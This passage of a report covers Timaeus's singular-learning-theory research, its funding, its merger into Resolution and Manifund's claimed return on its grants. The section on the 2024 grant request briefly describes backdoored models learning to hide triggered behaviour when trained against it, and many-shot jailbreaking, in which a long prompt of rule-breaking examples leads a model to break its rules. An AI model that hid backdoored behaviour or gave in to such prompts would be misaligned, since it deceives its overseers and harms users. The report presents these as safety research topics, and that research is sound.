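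By 2025 the team was applying the estimator to far larger models. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, used Pythia, a family of public language models with saved checkpoints from training, in sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, funded the work. Since no one knows the true λ of these models, Urdshals and colleagues compared the estimates with something they could measure, which was how coarsely they could round a model's weights before its loss rose by 0.5. In theory, for a model with d parameters and a tolerance ε, the number of bits needed per weight is about

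(λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

so a model with a higher λ should need finer rounding. Over much of training it did. A straight line fitted the relationship with an R² of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

The fit excludes some checkpoints, and both quantities rise during training, which would produce a correlation even if they had little else in common. The fit still suggests that the estimates contain real information about complexity. Urdshals and colleagues named two main limitations: the estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) illustrates the sensitivity to settings with repeated measurements of one trained model in which only the settings changed. The estimate varied systematically with the strength of the pull towards the trained weights, so comparisons between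 models make sense only if the settings stay the same.

The theory behind the sampler is also incomplete. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) showed that the standard proofs that such samplers work rely on assumptions that fail even for linear networks with more than one layer. They then tested five samplers on networks with known learning coefficients and up to about 100 million parameters. The samplers still recovered useful local information, though nobody has yet explained why, and a version that adapts its step size to each weight did best.

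The most serious challenge came from Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), who were outside the group. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, they first identified a circuit for matching brackets in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model by intervening on its parts, then measured the local geometry of all 144 attention heads and other components at 154 checkpoints. This comes close to the comparison with known circuits promised in the 2023 proposal, but it covers only one circuit.

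Ji and colleagues found that when a component became more important to the task, the loss around its weights usually became steeper, with a median correlation of 0.51. Much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. A measure closer to the LLC tracked changes in importance across components in general, but not the growth of circuit components that had already formed.

They also found that at this scale the usual sampler settings move each weight by several times its own size and change the model's predictions. Pulling the weights back strongly enough to prevent this makes the estimate reflect little except the pull. Because the samples are supposed to describe the immediate surroundings of the solution, this casts doubt on what earlier estimates for large models measured. The result on compression can still hold, because an estimate can track a model's overall complexity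 without being an accurate λ. But an estimate from a billion-parameter model is weak evidence about any particular circuit.

### Choosing the training data

The most ambitious use of these tools is to influence what a network learns. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, start from susceptibilities, which measure how a quantity such as the LLC of one component responds to a small change in the data. In their notation,

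dμ = χ dh

where dh is the change in the mix of data, dμ is the resulting change in the measured quantities, and χ is the table of susceptibilities. Interpretability uses χ to learn about the network's structure. Patterning runs the equation backwards: the researcher chooses the desired dμ and solves for the smallest dh that should produce it.

Wang and Murfet first retrained the 3-million-parameter language model from the 2024 study. They used susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely linked to the induction circuit, then gave those tokens zero, one, two or four times their normal weight in training. With zero weight, induction heads barely formed. With extra weight they formed sooner, and models at four times the normal weight often had three of them instead of the usual one or two. The effect is not very surprising, since a network that isn't rewarded for predicting repeated phrases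 is unlikely to learn to do it. The method is useful because it found the relevant tokens from the geometry.

The second experiment was a better test. Small transformers learned to judge whether strings of brackets were correctly nested, but the training data left out every string that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A model could therefore score perfectly by checking the nesting or by just counting brackets, and only testing it on the missing strings could show which rule it had learned. On the original data, most models counted, and average accuracy on the missing strings was 31%.

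Wang and Murfet then added examples chosen to raise the LLC of the nesting solution, which should make models less likely to learn it. All 100 retrained models learned to count, and accuracy fell to 0.4%. Examples meant to favour nesting raised accuracy to about 50%. Both sets changed what the models learned in the predicted direction, although neither contained a string for which counting and nesting give different answers.

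This is the best evidence so far that the Bayesian theory can guide ordinary training, and it goes beyond the correlations of 2024 because the researchers intervened. But the change towards the correct rule, the one a developer would want, was the weaker of the two. The added examples were also supposed to work by making counting more complex, but instead they lowered the LLC of both solutions, and that of nesting by more. Wang and Murfet suggested that the equation, which holds for very small changes in the data, may not hold for changes of this size. In 2023 the team had expected concrete new alignment techniques within two years. Patterning came after two and a half, and so far it has worked only in very small models.

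## 2023 to 2026: later funding, the merger into Resolution and the claimed return

At its launch, Timaeus said it could use another $500,000 on top of the Manifund money. If the research went as the founders expected, they planned to raise between $1 million and $5 million in the second quarter of 2024. Timaeus received a grant of that size in January 2025.

### Later grants

The first large grant arrived within months. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to AI safety work, gave Timaeus $426,000 through SFF and $29,400 through Lightspeed, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (2023) list for the second half of that year. Manifund later attributed the combined $455,000 to SFF. Abramovitch had put the SFF grant at $500,000, "if I am not mistaken", and Richardson used the same figure, probably a rounded one, in 2025. Lightspeed paid its grants in two tranches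 and gave Timaeus nothing in the first.

Abramovitch considered further regrants to Timaeus "off the table" for the time being because of the SFF grant. This fits the policy Manifund (2025) later set out for its regrantors, which was to look for small projects that larger funders had not yet noticed and to avoid funding what those funders would fund anyway.

By February 2024 the organisation had six people and enough money to last until October. It paid well below the usual rates in AI safety research, and Timaeus (2024) warned that it would eventually lose good researchers as a result. By mid-2024 it had raised about $800,000 from Manifund, SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. If that total includes the first Manifund grant, as it seems to, only about $200,000 had come in since Tallinn's two grants.

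Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving later in 2025, then made two grants totalling $1,557,000. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) records them under January 2025, and they are evidently the "$1.5m" in Manifund's account. Manifund also lists a $2 million grant from the same funder that year. The stated reason for the January grants was that singular learning theory might explain how training data and network architecture determine the way models generalise. The record doesn't mention phase transitions, the subject of the 2023 proposal. Open Philanthropy's interest was closer to what Kosoy had considered most valuable in the theory.

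Timaeus (2025) put its funding for that year at around $2.5 million, for a team of eight that would soon grow to as many as 12.

### The 2024 request

Before the Open Philanthropy grants, Timaeus returned to Manifund in mid-2024 with a proposal titled *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, asking for $670,000 over eight months. The budget included $355,000 for researchers' salaries, $145,000 for the salaries of the core team and support staff, and $55,000 for computing. The rest was for travel, administration and a reserve.

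In the request, Timaeus described the first project as a success and proposed to apply its tools to four safety problems. The first concerned backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. Hubinger, the largest donor of 2023, and colleagues had found that training a model against a backdoor could teach it to hide the behaviour better, and Timaeus wanted to test whether a preference for simple changes during training explained this. The second project was to detect backdoors by measuring the LLC on particular kinds of data. The third was to study many-shot jailbreaking, in which a user fills a long prompt with examples of a model breaking its rules until the real model does the same. The fourth was an evaluation that would examine how a model produces its answers as well as the answers themselves.

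Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, supported the request. He was impressed by how quickly Timaeus had built a team and produced research, and gave it some credit for getting other groups to study networks over the course of training. But he had not evaluated the research in depth and did not know singular learning theory well enough to judge whether it could work. He had also seen other elegant theories of neural networks explain little in practice, so he wanted more evidence than usual for this one. Like Abramovitch and Kidd a year earlier, he was backing the people, and he expected them to move on to something else if the theory turned out to be a dead end.

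Gleave declared two conflicts of interest. He advised Timaeus informally about once a month, and Hoogland effectively rented a desk from FAR.AI's co-working space, which might earn a little more if Timaeus grew. Austin Chen approved the grant and said Manifund would very likely let Gleave fund FAR.AI itself, as long as he disclosed it. In 2025, Richardson was less comfortable with that kind of grant, and cited a $250,000 grant that a regrantor had made to a project of his own organisation as a poor fit for the programme.

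Timaeus received $80,680, or 12% of what it asked for. Hoogland closed the project in August 2026, more than a year after the funded work stopped, and reported the outcome of each part.

| Proposed project | Outcome by August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Evaluation based on understanding | Became "singular psychometrics", which Timaeus did not publish; some ideas went into the 2025 paper on compressibility |
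| Backdoor detection | Not built; someone else completed a similar project with a related method |
| Simplicity bias and deceptive alignment | Became a position paper, *You Are What You Eat*; applied work continued in *Patterning* |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | Not done; a later paper, *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, covered related questions |

Timaeus finished none of the four as proposed. It could hardly have finished them all with an eighth of the money, and Hoogland also said its priorities changed during the research. The evaluation project, which got furthest, aimed to tell whether a model does well on a test because it has memorised the answers or because it has learned something general. In early 2025 Timaeus expected to finish it by April, with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) as a partner. By Hoogland's account, other researchers then arrived at some of its key ideas independently,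 which made it less worth publishing. The same thing happened with backdoor detection, so the ideas in both projects were worth pursuing, but the field did not need Timaeus to get them.

### Resolution

In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into a new nonprofit, which it was founding with researchers from AISI's Alignment Team. The founders first called it Sequent and renamed it Resolution within weeks. The seven founders were Geoffrey Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of AISI, and Hoogland, Murfet, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi of Timaeus. Irving, AISI's chief scientist, had earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and helped to develop the now standard method of training models on human feedback. Of the four people who had applied to Manifund in 2023, only Gietelink Oldenziel was not a founder.

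Resolution's founders argue that AI companies can observe whether a model behaves well in tests but have no principled reason to expect the same behaviour in situations they don't control. They want to supply such reasons, either through a better scientific understanding of deep learning or through mathematical guarantees about training methods. They plan to pursue several lines of research at once, automate as much of the work as they can, and employ 40 to 80 people within two years, though they write that all of these bets could fail.

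Singular learning theory is one part of this. The founders describe it as a possible source of "knobs", meaning the points in training at which developers can best influence a model, but concede that it can't tell developers how to set them. For that they look to scalable oversight, Irving's field, which studies how people can supervise AI systems that outperform them at a task. The two groups had already worked together, and the founders give that experience as one of their main reasons for merging. They add that one large organisation is easier to fund and can better afford the security precautions that AI companies may demand before sharing their strongest models.

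Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reports that in the week of 10 July, Resolution announced $160 million from Coefficient Giving, whose chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it the funder's biggest grant for technical AI safety so far. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. The grant was confirmed only six weeks after the first conversation.

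### The claimed return

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats Timaeus as a startup and the regrantors of 2023 as its first investors. The idea comes from impact markets, in which donors would own shares in the credit for a project and could later sell them to other funders. Nobody issued such shares in Timaeus, so the return is hypothetical.

Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and compares that with the $599,700 it counts as raised in 2023:

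$32,000,000 ÷ $599,700 ≈ 53

At 53 times their original value, the $143,000 of regrants would be worth $7.6 million, enough to cover the $5.2 million Manifund had regranted in its whole history. Manifund added that the investment could be the best AI safety grant of 2023 "in these terms".

The 20% is a guess. Manifund thought about half of the founding team came from Timaeus, then lowered the share because Irving might deserve much of the credit. There is some support for a figure of this size. Four of the seven founders came from Timaeus, but the research directors report to Irving, and learning theory is one of five research areas in which the founders express interest. Resolution has also taken on an agent foundations team, which studies the basic theory of agents and has its own research programme. These facts don't determine the exact share, and the result depends directly on it. At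 5%, the multiple is 13. The stake reaches $5.2 million only if the share is at least about 13.6%.

Manifund also counted the conditional $52 million in full. If only the base grant is counted, a 20% share gives a multiple of 36 and a stake of about $5.15 million, which roughly equals the regranting budget.

A further problem is dilution. Manifund assumed that Timaeus would have sold the same fraction of its equity every year. If that fraction were a fifth, the $599,700 raised in 2023 would value Timaeus at about $3.0 million, and the regrantors' $143,000 would have bought 4.8% of it. A fifth sold for $32 million in 2026 would value it at $160 million, which is indeed 53 times as much. But each sale of a fifth to new investors would leave the existing owners with four-fifths of their previous share. After rounds in 2024, 2025 and 2026, the regrantors would hold 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of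 their original stake. Their 4.8% would have shrunk to 2.4%, worth $3.9 million, or 27 times what they put in.

| Credited to Timaeus | Multiple | Stake | Multiple after dilution | Stake after dilution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of $160m | 13 | $1.91m | 7 | $0.98m |
| 10% of $160m | 27 | $3.82m | 14 | $1.95m |
| 20% of $108m | 36 | $5.15m | 18 | $2.64m |
| 20% of $160m | 53 | $7.63m | 27 | $3.91m |
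| 50% of $160m | 133 | $19.08m | 68 | $9.77m |

At a 20% share, the stake stays above $5.2 million only if Timaeus sold less than about 12% of its equity a year. Startups often sell more than that in an early round.

Manifund lowered its own estimate by treating all the 2023 donations as a single round, which priced Tallinn's grants the same as the regrants even though his came later and carried less risk. By the same arithmetic, his $455,400 would now be worth $24 million, so the formula does not account for Manifund having been first. If the $144,650 raised on Manifund had been a separate round, with a fifth sold in that round and in each of the next four, the multiple would be about 91 even after dilution, and the stake would be worth $13 million. Manifund's conclusion can therefore hold despite dilution, but only with a different set of invented share sales.

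### Money and impact

All of these figures measure how much money Timaeus and its successor attracted. A rising valuation is a return for an investor in a company, but a donor to AI safety wants safer AI, and a large grant is an expense that the funder hopes will help achieve it. Resolution had barely started when Manifund made its calculation. A member of Resolution's new agent foundations team wrote that most AI safety work, including the team's own, was unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence came soon.

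The size of the grant is somewhat informative, because Coefficient Giving presumably examined the people and their plans before committing $160 million. But it reflects an expert opinion about the future impact of an organisation with several research areas and a famous chief scientist. Part of the increase since 2023 also reflects growth in funding across the field. Resolution wrote that money for AI safety was growing fast and that more might come from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's stock market listing. When funding is growing like this, successful groups will tend to raise far more than they did three years earlier, whoever funded them first.

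Manifund chose the Timaeus grant as an example after it had succeeded. Manifund (2026) repeated the claim in an appeal for its next regranting programme. It sought at least $2 million, and ideally $5 million, and asked donors to add 5% for its running costs. The Timaeus grant came first in a list of "top hits", for which Manifund had asked Anthropic's Claude to rank its past regrants. Manifund defended this approach by arguing that a few large successes account for most of the value of such giving.

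That defence is partly persuasive, because venture investors also judge a fund by its total return, which usually depends on a few companies, and Manifund did compare its winner with the cost of all its regrants. But the comparison is only valid if the winner's value is real. It is also weak evidence of how the next programme will do, since one hit in three years could be luck, and regranting programmes without a hit have less reason to publish their returns.

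### Counterfactual impact

The best evidence that the grant made a difference comes from Hoogland, who told Richardson that it was the team's first research funding and let them start "months earlier than we otherwise would have". He was also "pretty sure" that it played a significant role in later grants from SFF and others, because other funders could see who was backing the work and why. Manifund (2025) also said that the public comments by Hubinger and Kidd had probably helped Timaeus get funding from SFF.

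Hoogland knew the team's finances better than anyone, but he was speaking about a donor who had supported him, for a review of that donor's best grants. He also could not see how SFF's evaluators reached their decision. In that round, six evaluators separately estimated the value of funding each applicant, and the procedure favoured projects that excited at least one of them. A public endorsement from Hubinger could therefore have mattered by persuading just one evaluator.

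SFF had other ways of hearing about the group, however. The team had applied to it before Manifund's regrantors gave any money. The same SFF list includes $20,000 for the organisers of the June summit, who received it before the round was complete. It also includes $50,900 from Lightspeed for a developmental interpretability project under the name Carroll, presumably Liam Carroll, who later joined Timaeus. So Tallinn's advisers were already supporting this small field in several places.

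Richardson, writing for Manifund in 2025, thought it "probable" but not guaranteed that Timaeus would have raised the later money anyway. This is hard to reconcile with the claim a year later that the first regrants had earned $7.6 million. A share in a company pays out even if the company didn't need that investor, but a donation has counterfactual impact only to the extent that things would have gone worse without it.

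As a rough test of the stronger claim, suppose that $32 million of Resolution's grant was due to Timaeus and that all of it was a gain for AI safety. For the regrants to have produced $5.2 million of that gain on average, there would have to be about a 16% chance that the whole gain depended on them. Richardson's "probable" is consistent with a chance of that size. But this calculation favors the claim, because Coefficient Giving would presumably have spent much of the $32 million on other safety work. If that work had been three-quarters as good, the required chance would be about 65%.

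The earlier start is easier to defend. SFF's money arrived later that autumn, so without the regrants the team would probably have waited a few months when it was in a hurry to hire. Manifund values such a gain by pointing to *AI 2040*, a forecast in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates its research. A three-month head start in 2023 is worth three months at that point only if Timaeus keeps all of it until then. Timaeus said that a lack of senior researchers was holding it back by early 2024. An earlier first grant would not necessarily have brought them in sooner.

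A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Manifund's (2026) essay proposed a simpler reward for early donors. When a larger funder backs a project that a smaller one has already supported, it would pay the smaller one back. SFF does something similar with its speculation grants, which a few people can make quickly before a round is decided. Repayment would give small funders a reason to go first, whereas they now have a reason to hold back if they expect a large funder to step in. Under this scheme, the regrantors would have had their $143,200 back by the end of 2023, in time to fund something else, without anyone having to guess their share of Resolution.
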